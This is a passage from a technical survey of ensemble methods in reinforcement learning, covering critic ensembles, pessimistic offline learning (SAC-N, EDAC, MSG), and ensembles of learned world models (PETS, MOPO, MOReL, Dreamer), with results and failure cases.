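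Their own algorithm, ED2, trains five actors, each with its own pair of critics, and lets one randomly chosen actor control each episode. They compared it with a version of SUNRISE that they rebuilt on the same base algorithm. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the median return was 6,862 for ED2, 5,507 for the base algorithm alone and 771 for the rebuilt SUNRISE. On the other three standard tasks, ED2 led SUNRISE by 9% to 27%, so the Ant result is an outlier.

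The most recent proposal combines the minimum with a penalty for disagreement. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, use the target

y = r + γ (min Q_i − α × standard deviation of the Q_i).

With two critics, the minimum equals the mean minus one standard deviation, so the target is the mean minus (1 + α) standard deviations, which makes the method a more pessimistic TD3. Soffair and Katz tested values of α from 0.1 to 1 on six simulated robots, with five runs per setting. The average gains were largest at α = 0.2, where the method outperformed TD3 by 18.5% and SAC, another actor-critic method with two critics, by 18.8%. Only the gain over SAC was statistically significant.

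These results are weaker evidence on stability than on performance. Soffair and Katz averaged each run's best score, which ignores any later collapse. The spread across runs narrowed sharply on some tasks but widened on others. For Humanoid with SAC, the spread rose from 417 to 3,200 at α = 0.1, while the average return fell from 6,500 to 3,700. They also measured how much the critics disagreed, rather than how far their estimates were from actual returns. The disagreement fell, but critics that agree more may still share an error, so this doesn't establish that overestimation fell.

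Larger critics with stronger regularisation (methods that stop a network from fitting noise) might make the minimum unnecessary, since smaller errors leave less for the actor to exploit. Januszewski and colleagues found that changing the network size worked less well than using an ensemble. The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a second trained Q-function or a stronger penalty still improves common algorithms. But none of these comparisons removes the minimum from a large, heavily regularised critic, so they don't show whether it is still needed there.

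### How sharing can weaken the members

An ensemble can also make its members worse. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) studied ensembles in which every member has its own policy, one member acts in each episode, and all learn from the pooled experience. With ten members, each gathers about a tenth of the data it learns from.

In tests on 55 Atari games and four simulated robots, individual members of these ensembles did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data in most of the games and on three of the four robots. Combining the members by voting or averaging often, but not always, made up the difference. In most games where the Atari ensemble beat a single agent, its individual members did not, so most of the benefit came from voting rather than better exploration.

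To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches of data, with one acting in 90% of episodes and the other in 10%. The second agent did much worse. This performance gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Since both agents trained on the same data, the difference must come from how little of it the second agent had gathered itself. A plausible explanation is that an agent corrects an inflated estimate by trying the action and getting a lower return than estimated, and an ensemble member that rarely acts gets few such corrections.

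Of the obvious remedies, storing more experience helped on some robot tasks but not consistently on Atari, and training each member more often on its own data didn't help. Using fewer members or sharing layers improved the individual members but made them more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting. Lin and colleagues propose Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning, which gives every member extra outputs that learn to predict the other members' values. These outputs only train the member's internal layers to handle situations that the others encounter, and never choose actions. On Humanoid, this cut the gap between a single agent and a member from roughly 3,000 points to around 500, and the combined policy did best on both sets of tasks. The method increased the number of parameters in the Atari networks by at most 5%.

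The curse does not extend to ensembles with a single acting policy, such as Maxmin and REDQ, where the greater danger is that the members become copies of each other. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained pairs of networks with Maxmin or with averaged targets. By the end, the two networks' output layers were more than 96% similar in almost every case, by a standard measure of similarity between activations. If the members become identical, their minimum and mean both equal a single estimate, and the overestimation bias returns in full.

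In one Maxmin run that Sheikh and Bölöni examined closely, returns were high when the networks differed and low when they were most alike. They then added a training term that rewards differences between the networks in the size of their weights, measured with income inequality metrics such as the Gini coefficient. The similarity of the networks' outputs fell to around 90%. The best variants at least doubled the return on one of three games and raised it by at least half on another.

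The gains are large, but the explanation for them is less certain. Two networks can have weights of very different sizes and still compute the same function. Similarity between activations is also not a direct measure of how strongly the members' errors correlate, which determines the bias.

### Steadier training and safety

Januszewski and colleagues measured three kinds of stability: whether a finished policy earns similar returns each time it runs, whether separate training runs end at similar returns, and whether performance drops sharply during training. ED2 did better than three other algorithms on each measure. On Humanoid, its returns varied by about 1% of the average from one test to the next, compared with up to 11% for the others.

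Such steadiness has some value for safety, because a consistent policy can be assessed with fewer tests than an erratic one, and a sudden collapse is dangerous when training on a real machine. But all three measures concern return. In the lava field, the riskier path along the edge has the higher average return, so an agent with perfectly accurate values still takes it. A more stable algorithm would only make it choose that path more reliably. Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates would not help either once the critics had seen enough falls to agree on the path's value, because there would be little disagreement left to penalise.

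*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) measured safety separately. It addresses primacy bias, in which networks that update many times per step overfit their earliest experience. Periodically resetting the network's weights while keeping the stored experience helps, but after each reset performance collapses and the agent forgets which states to avoid.

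Their method resets the members of an ensemble one at a time:

1. Each member proposes an action.
2. The critic that has gone longest without a reset scores all the proposals.
3. The agent picks one at random, with higher-scoring proposals more likely.

A freshly reset member therefore rarely controls the agent until it has learned something. How often it takes control before then depends on a setting for how strongly the scores count. With two members on a simulated humanoid, a high value of this setting almost eliminated the collapses.

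To make the method safer, Kim and colleagues added a second score that estimates the risk of harm from each proposed action. They tested it on three Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots incur a cost for entering hazardous areas. Plain resets raised the return slightly over an agent without resets, but greatly increased the cost during training. The two-member ensemble achieved a higher return than plain resets at a much lower training cost. Since the resets had caused the extra cost, this suggests that an ensemble can reduce a danger that another training technique introduces. However, the method depends on the oldest critics estimating the hazards correctly, because it doesn't check their scores against those of other members.

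## Pessimistic value ensembles for learning from fixed data

Offline learning is the clearest test of pessimism because the agent cannot correct an inflated estimate by trying the action. In *PEBL*, Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2021) note that small overestimates can compound until the Q-values diverge.

An and colleagues tested SAC on 18 simulated-robot datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. SAC averaged 16.2, even though it already takes the minimum of two critics. Imitating the recorded actions averaged 49.9.

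The risk of overestimation depends on how the data was collected. Random actions cover many situations, which makes overestimation less likely, but it takes far more of them to reveal good behaviour. Expert demonstrations show good behaviour but cover only a narrow range of actions, and values outside that range can be overestimated with no data to correct them.

### A penalty on uncertain actions

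One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the policy that recorded the data. This works, but it limits how far the agent can improve on a mediocre recording. PEBL instead penalises actions whose values are uncertain. It lowers the target by the members' standard deviation,

y = r + γ (mean of Q_i(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Q_i(s′, a′)),

and it chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound. The lower target keeps errors from compounding, and the cautious choice steers the policy away from actions that the data cannot vouch for.

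An uncertainty penalty lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data only to the extent that the ensemble members disagree about them. Suppose a delivery robot's dataset contains only speeds up to 5 km/h. A method that stays close to the data keeps the robot at about those speeds. An uncertainty penalty allows 6 km/h if the members agree that it increases the return, and rules out 15 km/h if they disagree widely about its value.

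### SAC-N and EDAC

An and colleagues tested how well the minimum works on its own. Their SAC-N is SAC with N critics instead of two. Every critic's target uses the lowest of the N estimates, and the actor learns to maximise the lowest estimate. The earlier approximation for the expected minimum implies that adding critics subtracts more standard deviations from the mean.

This simple change beat CQL (Conservative Q-Learning), the leading method at the time, which lowers the values of actions outside the dataset without measuring how uncertain those values are. SAC-N also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did. Ten critics were enough for HalfCheetah, but SAC-N needed 200 to 500 for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

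An and colleagues trace this to the critics' gradients, the rates at which their value estimates change with the action. Suppose three critics all value a recorded action at 10. If their estimates rise by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for each unit the action moves, the minimum one unit away is 11.9, so the actor moves there even though the data contains no such action. If the slopes are −2, 0 and 2 instead, the minimum one unit away is 8, and the actor doesn't move. Real robots have several motors, so the critics' estimates can differ for most changes to an action but remain similar for one particular combination of motor changes. An and colleagues prove that when the gradients are nearly aligned, there is always a direction in which the variance of the estimates, and therefore the penalty, is small.

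Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a training term that reduces the similarity between each pair of critics' gradients at the recorded actions. With 50 critics on the hopper-medium dataset, which comes from a half-trained policy, the score was 7.3 without this term and 101.6 with it. SAC-N had needed 500 critics for about the same result. The totals over the 18 datasets were close, as the table shows (time and memory are for hopper-medium):

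| Method | Critics | Average score | Hopper-medium score | Seconds per 1,000 updates | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | – | 49.9 | 54.1 | – | – |
| SAC | 2 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 2 | 73.7 | 61.9 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 10–500 | 84.5 | 100.3 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 10–50 | 85.2 | 101.6 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

An and colleagues found that pushing the critics' slopes apart, as EDAC does, worked much better than pushing their values apart. When they rewarded a wide spread of values directly, the best return on expert data from a two-legged walker was 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. The spread also grew at the recorded actions, where the critics ought to agree, and the values either exploded or fell far too low.

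The weight on the gradient term also needs tuning. On Hopper data from random actions, the weight that worked well on hopper-medium cut the score from 25.3 to 6.7. Neither algorithm did well on the harder tasks with a simulated robotic hand, and no method scored above 6 on hammering a nail or relocating a ball.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, re-ran SAC-N and EDAC in their own code. EDAC again had the highest average score across nine locomotion datasets, at 92.9, but SAC-N scored only 40.8 on hopper-medium. On six maze datasets called AntMaze, both algorithms scored exactly 0, while imitation averaged 17.2.

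### Shared and independent targets

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, blame the shared target. In SAC-N, EDAC and most similar algorithms, every critic trains towards one pessimistic number. Their own algorithm, MSG, lets each critic train towards its own estimate and applies the pessimism only when it updates the policy:

| | Target for critic i | What the policy maximises |
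|---|---|---|
| Shared targets | r + γ (mean − standard deviation of all Q(s′, a′)) | Mean − standard deviation |
| Independent targets | r + γ Q_i(s′, a′) | Mean − standard deviation |

In practice, MSG subtracts four or eight standard deviations. The two versions differ by two lines of code, but a penalty shared across the ensemble can raise value estimates instead of lowering them.

For example, suppose two critics' value estimates are linear in the action, and the data contains only actions 0 and 1. Each critic's estimate for action 2 is then twice its estimate for action 1, minus its estimate for action 0. Both critics' estimates for action 1 are 10. Their estimates differ for the state that follows action 0, so each critic has its own target for action 0. These targets are 7 and 13, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

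- With independent targets, the critics' estimates for action 2 are 13 and 7. The lower confidence bound is 10 − 3 = 7.
- With shared targets, both critics learn 10 − 3 = 7 for action 0. Both then estimate 20 − 7 = 13 for action 2, and since they agree, nothing is subtracted.

Without pessimism, the estimate for action 2 would be 10. The same uncertainty lowers it by 3 in one case and raises it by 3 in the other. Lowering a target at one point can raise the estimate elsewhere because networks extrapolate.

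Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let C be a matrix that records how strongly each target in the dataset affects the estimate for each next state, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which adds up this influence over repeated updates. Let ε be the random part of a member's estimates that its starting weights leave behind. The penalties are then

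- independent: √(average of (Bε)²)
- shared: B × √(average of ε²)

where the averages run over members and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The independent penalty is the square root of an average of squares, so it can never be negative. The shared penalty multiplies a positive quantity by B, and B can have negative entries.

To check that this can happen, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics on random data, with 25 recorded steps and 60 numbers describing each state and action. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one action. This shows the flaw is easy to produce, but it is weak evidence of how often the flaw occurs in real tasks, where the data is neither random nor so scarce. In a second toy problem, a one-dimensional corridor with a gap in the data, shared targets approximated the independent lower bound reasonably well.

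The AntMaze results are more telling. A four-legged robot has to walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite one. The dataset contains walks along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is at the goal, so the agent has to combine pieces of different walks. The comparison method here is IQL (Implicit Q-Learning), which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions at all:

| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
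|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The same code failed to solve the mazes when the critics shared targets, whether those targets used the minimum or the lower confidence bound, and with either 4 or 64 critics. Most of the MSG results also rely on an extra term, borrowed from CQL, that favours recorded actions. MSG scored 72.6 on the large maze without this term, so the ensemble supplied all the pessimism in that case.

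### Why EDAC does well anyway

The two groups succeeded on different tasks, which partly explains how EDAC can lead on locomotion despite using shared targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the locomotion datasets as close to imitation problems because they contain a narrow range of behaviour. An agent that stays near the data already does fairly well on them, so a penalty with the wrong sign far from the data may never affect it. EDAC's zero scores on AntMaze, in tests by Tarasov and colleagues, fit this explanation.

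The formulas for the two penalties imply that shared targets can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose each state along an endless path adds an unrelated error with standard deviation σ, and γ is 0.99. Shared targets subtract σ at every step, for a discounted total of 100σ. With independent targets, the errors partly cancel before the spread is measured, and the penalty is about 7.1σ. The effect of a large penalty may also depend on the distance to the reward. A hopping robot earns reward at every step, which can offset the penalty, but in a maze with a single distant reward, the penalty could far exceed the reward.

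Finally, EDAC uses a gradient term to keep its critics different from one another, which the ablations in *Why So Pessimistic?* did not include. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that diversity can collapse when critics share targets. Replacing two critics that shared a minimum with four independent ones raised the method's scores by at least 10 points on every medium and large AntMaze dataset. The comparison changed both the number of critics and their independence, so it can't separate the two effects.

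None of this fully explains why, on locomotion with the shared minimum, An and colleagues got better results from more critics while Ghasemipour and colleagues saw performance drop on 7 of 12 datasets when they went from 4 critics to 64. An and colleagues chose the number of critics, N, separately for each robot, which could account for much of the difference. SAC-N also collapsed on hopper-medium in the re-run, which suggests that its results are fragile.

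Independence does not help if nothing in the data makes the members disagree. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that narrow expert data from Hopper made the critics overconfident outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues likewise found that MSG could need its extra term on expert datasets, because an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions cannot predict how bad they are. The members again share an error, even though expert data looks like the best data to learn from.

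### Cheaper substitutes for separate networks

Training 64 separate critics slowed MSG to 11% of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs in which the members share most of their weights:

- A multi-head ensemble shares everything but the output branches, as Bootstrapped DQN does.
- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several copies of the input at once and returns one prediction for each.
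- A batch ensemble has one shared weight matrix per layer, which each member rescales with its own small vectors.

With 64 members, these three methods ran at 88%, 61% and 29% of the speed of a single critic. All three had worked well in supervised learning, and batch ensembles also did well on locomotion. On AntMaze, all three were unreliable and failed with most settings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) revisits the idea with a shared matrix and two vectors per member in each layer. The method trains on the lowest head's estimate, and updates pass only through that head, which saves further computation. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on D4RL with close to the computation of a single network. The design resembles a batch ensemble, so these results suggest that the training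 method matters as much as the amount of sharing.

Another option is to drop the ensemble and estimate its disagreement directly. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, do this with two networks, a fixed random network g and a learner u:

1. For each recorded step, compute an artificial reward, g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next.
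2. Train u to estimate the value of the policy under this reward. By construction, the correct answer is g itself.
3. Use the squared difference between u and g as the uncertainty.

If the data covers everything the policy will do, u can recover g and the difference disappears. Suppose instead that the policy's third action is missing from the data and u is wrong about it by 3. With γ = 0.9, u is then wrong by 2.7 one step earlier and by 2.43 two steps earlier. The uncertainty at the start of a path therefore reflects gaps further along it, which a simple check for unfamiliar states would miss.

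Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the squared difference equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble of independently trained Q-functions. They tested ordinary networks in a small grid world with four coloured doors. The data came from an expert policy that always failed at certain doors, such as those on the north wall. Before each task, the agent could reject the doors it was most uncertain about. On the largest grids, the average return was 3.39 with random rejection, 4.64 with a 3-member ensemble, 6.53 with 35 members and 6.72 with the new method.

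This is good evidence that one model can replace a large ensemble for ranking tasks by uncertainty. It does not yet show that the estimate works as a penalty during training, where optimizing the actor favors actions whose penalty is too small. An estimate that matches an ensemble's disagreement also misses errors that all the ensemble's members share.

### How many critics, and how much pessimism

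Several results suggest that very large ensembles are seldom necessary. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) trained on batches of 10,000 examples instead of 256, which let it use 25 critics on hopper-medium where SAC-N used 500. ReBRAC, which has two critics and a term that keeps the policy near the data, averaged 78.4 on AntMaze in tests by Tarasov and colleagues. MSG with 64 critics averaged 83.6 on an earlier version of the same datasets.

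Reducing the ensemble from two critics to one is harder. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces ALBUM, a method that trains a single critic without a target network. In the paper's experiments, removing the second critic from ReBRAC and from FQL, another strong method, made both perform worse on a large maze and a robot manipulation task. Small ensembles thus still help current algorithms, though a method with a different training objective can work without them.

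The size of the penalty is still hard to set. A standard deviation of 0.5 may mean high uncertainty in one task and low in another, so *UNIQ* divides the ensemble's disagreement by a typical prediction error on held-out data. Without this step, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 59.3 to 16.1. An ensemble of five members also penalised that kind of data too heavily, and three worked better.

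No single penalty weight suited every task. Subtracting one standard deviation gave 77.4 on a walker dataset and 13.7 on the Hopper dataset, while subtracting nothing gave 82.5 and 58.1. Each figure comes from one training run. *UNIQ* averaged 85.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, below EDAC's 92.9, but used an estimated tenth of the memory. Its held-out data can be used to set the scale of the disagreement, but not to test the estimates for unrecorded actions.

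### What benchmark return leaves out

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many published scores are not truly offline. Researchers often train many policies with different settings, try them in the real environment and report the best. For a pessimistic ensemble, those settings include the number of critics and the strength of the penalty. A hospital or carmaker that can't test policies freely would have to choose these settings another way, and could get a much worse result than published.

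Choosing a policy from a few trial episodes can also favor a worse one. Among ReBRAC policies trained on hopper-medium, Jackson and colleagues found a group with a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. When they simulated choosing a policy this way, the chance of picking one from this group initially rose as they tried more policies.

The scores are average returns in the same simulator that produced the data. They show that pessimism improves reliability by preventing the collapse that ordinary SAC suffers, but they don't measure how often a robot falls, how badly its worst episodes go, or how it performs on a slippery floor.

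An uncertainty penalty also does not necessarily favour the safer action. If a fall in the lava field example scores −500 instead, the path along the edge averages 13 points and the detour averages 24.7, so the detour is both safer and better rewarded. But if the dataset contains thousands of trips along the edge and only a few detours, the critics' estimates may be nearly identical for the edge and have a standard deviation of 15 for the detour. Subtracting one standard deviation gives the detour a lower confidence bound of 9.7, while the edge path's bound stays close to 13, so the pessimistic agent takes the edge path.

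## Ensembles of learned world models

A critic estimates a single number for an unrecorded action, its value, whereas a world model predicts the states that follow, one step at a time. An agent can therefore train on simulated trajectories that go beyond its data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) argues that this suits offline learning because the model learns from every recorded step, even where there is no reward, and because its training targets are observed states rather than its own estimates. The risk is that the agent also learns from errors in the model's predictions.

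### How a policy exploits its model

Model exploitation occurs when a policy trained inside a learned world model learns to exploit errors that inflate its predicted reward. For example, a delivery robot may have only ever taken corners at up to 5 km/h, while its world model extrapolates that it can take them at 15 km/h. Training favours fast cornering because it saves time and earns more reward in the model, but on a real street the robot tips over.

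Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express the problem as a gap C between two returns:

real return ≥ return in the model − C.

In the bound, C grows with the model's worst one-step error and with the length of the imagined run. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an early error affects every later step. If the worst error is the same at every step and there is no discount, the bound allows a gap about 23 times as large for a 50-step run as for a 10-step run. Short runs therefore limit exploitation of the model's errors, but they can also make the agent short-sighted.

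Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) explain in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the usual precautions against overfitting don't prevent this. Those precautions make a model accurate on states like the ones in its data, but policy training steers the agent towards states where data is scarce. When the researchers trained a policy for a simulated swimming robot inside a single model, the return in the model rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

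### Probabilistic ensembles

The most common kind of world-model ensemble follows Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each member of a probabilistic ensemble predicts a distribution over the next state, usually a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². If the state is a single number, training minimises

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²,

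where s′ is the state that actually followed. A predicted variance that is too small inflates the first term and one that is too large inflates the second, so on familiar inputs σ² settles near the true noise. Each member trains on its own bootstrap resample of the data.

The variance of the combined prediction then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ.

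The first part is noise, which remains however much data the agent collects. The second is disagreement. Suppose five members predict how many metres a robot needs to stop:

| Situation | Members' means | Noise variance | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet leaves, common in the data | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| High speed, absent from the data | 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |

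The totals are nearly equal, but more data would help only at high speed. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take any value on inputs unlike the training data. The 0.1 in the second row therefore means little, and only the disagreement can indicate that data is missing.

### Planning and training across members

Chua and colleagues built their ensemble into PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which has no policy network and plans afresh at every step:

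1. Draw many candidate sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the current state and assign each copy to one of five members.
3. Move each copy forward by sampling from its member's predicted distribution. A copy can keep its member for the whole run or switch at random at every step.
4. Score the sequence by its average reward over the copies.
5. Draw new candidates close to the best ones, and repeat.
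6. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again.

On HalfCheetah, PETS matched the final performance of SAC with an eighth of the data, and it needed 125 times less data than PPO, another widely used algorithm without a world model. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model, probabilistic ensembles did best on three of four tasks, and a single network without a noise estimate did worst. A single probabilistic network generally beat an ensemble whose members did not estimate noise, so disagreement among members accounts for only part of the gain.

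PETS reduces model exploitation but does not rule it out. Suppose one ensemble member predicts that a plan will earn 100 and the other four predict that it will earn nothing. The average is 20, so PETS ranks this plan above one that all five members score at 15. If the plan fails, PETS adds the failure to its training data, and the next model is more accurate.

ME-TRPO, the algorithm of Kurutach and colleagues, trains a policy instead of planning:

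1. Train all members on the real data so far, from different starting weights and with the examples in different orders.
2. Generate imagined runs, picking a random member to predict each step.
3. Update the policy on these runs with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.
4. After every five updates, test the policy in each member separately. If it has improved in fewer than 70% of them and doesn't soon recover, stop and collect new real data.

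With five members, the last rule requires improvement in at least four, so a policy can't pass just by exploiting one member's error. ME-TRPO performed as well as algorithms without a world model on six simulated robots, with about 100 times less data. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one member to 5, 10 and 20.

The random choice of member also mattered. When Kurutach and colleagues instead used the mean or median prediction at each step, the policy still overfitted, and on HalfCheetah its performance fell late in training. This is probably because the mean of five predictions is one fixed model, which a policy can exploit like any other. The members also all learn from the same experience, so they tend to infer the same friction, for example, whereas a designer of hand-built simulators can give each one a different friction.

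### Penalties and penalty states

An offline agent can't collect new data to correct its model, so two algorithms from May 2020 make the model itself pessimistic. MOPO, from Yu and colleagues, lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u is an upper bound on the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The justification has three steps:

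1. The gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return is a discounted sum over the imagined run. Each term is the error that one prediction causes in the value of the next state.
2. Nobody knows these value errors, but each is at most c times the distance between the predicted and true distributions, where c depends on how large values can get.
3. If u is at least as large as that distance, then setting λ = γc makes the return in the penalised model a lower bound on the real return.

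The penalty required for the guarantee is severe. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, then c is 100 and λ is 99. A prediction that misplaces 1% of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.99, which nearly cancels even the maximum reward. Practical versions tune λ instead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

They also have to replace u, because calculating u requires the true dynamics. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments used only the largest noise that any member predicted, and later work tried measures of disagreement. In the stopping example, the noise measure would penalise the familiar wet leaves more than the untried high speed.

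MOPO outperformed earlier offline methods on D4RL and on two tasks that differed from the ones in the data. Part of the advantage came from having a model. Yu and colleagues found that a standard model-based algorithm with no penalty beat SAC by a wide margin on two tasks, even with a single model.

MOReL, by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. An imagined run that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. In the practical version, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, a pair is unknown if

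largest distance between any two members' predicted next states > threshold.

MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, against 5 of 20 for the best earlier algorithm. Its theory also shows that a policy's return in the learned model is a lower bound on its real return, up to an error term. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. Even if the model's predictions misplace at most 0.1% of the probability for every state-action pair classed as known, the bound allows its estimate of a policy's return to be 19.8 too high.

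MOPO and MOReL differ most when a good route passes through a few unfamiliar states. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra points but includes two uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 2. MOPO takes the shortcut for a net gain of 6, whereas MOReL ends the run at the first uncertain step if the disagreement there exceeds its threshold. Which is better depends on whether the model is right about the shortcut. Both algorithms' guarantees require a true bound on the model's error, which disagreement can't provide because it misses errors the ensemble members share.

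### Results on real robots

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model describes the robot's body with 45 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and takes the last 32 time steps as input. Five output heads on a shared network each predict the next state, and the penalty is λ times the variance of their predicted means. Over an imagined run, this variance rose along with the prediction error, while the predicted noise stayed low.

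Whether the robot could walk depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but the robot collided or failed to walk when Li and colleagues tested them outside it. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still or barely moved. With λ at 1, it walked steadily. Across three simulated robots, the method did better with the penalty than without it, most clearly on the two walking robots.

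Li and colleagues then trained a policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot and ran it on the hardware, without using a physics simulator at any stage. The recordings came from a competent policy and included no falls or collisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task easier, since the model only had to be accurate for a narrow range of behaviour. It also left the ensemble members with no examples of falls to learn from.

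The other approach is to stop using the model once it becomes unreliable. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that when each step uses a randomly chosen member, disagreement enters the run as if it were noise, and on a simple random walk the imagined runs spread out much further than real ones. Their method, Infoprop, does the following:

1. Combine the members into one prediction, with more weight on those that predict less noise.
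2. Estimate how much information about the real environment the disagreement has cost at this step, and add it to a running total.
3. End the run if the uncertainty at this step or the running total passes its limit.

The running total catches runs in which small errors build up even though each step looks acceptable. With this method, a policy learned to race the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable one-wheeled robot, after 11 minutes of real experience and clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller. The same group has built safety filters on such ensembles. However, Infoprop assumes that the combined prediction is unbiased wherever the models largely agree, so it does not account for errors they share.

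### Imagined runs that drift back to familiar states

The models described so far predict physical quantities. A robot that relies on a camera usually uses a latent world model, which compresses each image into a short list of learned numbers (the latent state) and predicts how those numbers change. Dreamer, a leading family of agents with such models, trains its policy on sequences of latent states that its world model predicts.

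Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement still reveals errors in this setting. They trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks, five times each, and added five networks that predict the next latent state. From each trained model they generated 50-step imagined runs, starting from the states where the five predictors disagreed least and those where they disagreed most. They then used a decoder to convert the latent states into body positions and compared these with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

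The error in body position grew over the run from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the runs from familiar starts. In the runs from unfamiliar starts, it began high, as it should, but quickly fell to the same low level. These imagined runs had drifted back to regions of latent space that the training data covered well, even though the real robot would not have gone there.

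Ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step, assuming the current imagined state is correct. Suppose an imagined run starts with a robot on ice, and the model predicts a next state that looks like driving on a dry road. All members can predict what follows from that state, so they agree from then on. MOPO's penalty would affect only the first steps, and MOReL would have to end the run during those steps or not at all.

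This drift can also inflate predicted rewards. In imagined runs, the model consistently predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, but its reward predictions were accurate when it received a real observation at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the well-covered regions are also the well-rewarded ones, because a trained agent spends most of its time doing well. They did not measure how much this harms the policy.

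For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined a probabilistic ensemble that predicts the physical state of HalfCheetah. Its imagined runs from unfamiliar starts became unstable, and both error and disagreement stayed high. The contrast with latent world models rests on plots of selected runs, and the researchers describe the drift in those models as an observation, not a definitive finding. They suspect the drift comes from how the models learn their latent space. If so, a better measure of disagreement would not be enough to fix it.

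*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a compatible result for DreamerV3, a later version of the agent. Disagreement ranked errors correctly only near the training data. On new data, a fixed score that also accounted for how well the training data covered each input ranked errors worse than disagreement alone.

### When the floor becomes slippery

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, December 2026) tested what happens when the physics changes, using DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen encoder (a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed). A smaller network, the predictor, predicts the next features from the encoder's features for the last three frames, the actions, and the robot's position and velocity. In the task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table.

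Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors as an ensemble. They also trained a probe, a small network that estimates the block's position from the features, so that they could measure errors as physical distances. Midway through 200 runs they changed one thing and compared each run with an identical one without the change. The predictors received real frames at every step and predicted one step ahead, which gave them the best chance of registering the change:

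| Change | Physical error | Gap between prediction and next observation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Hard shove to the block, at the step it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | No real change | – | × 1.13 |

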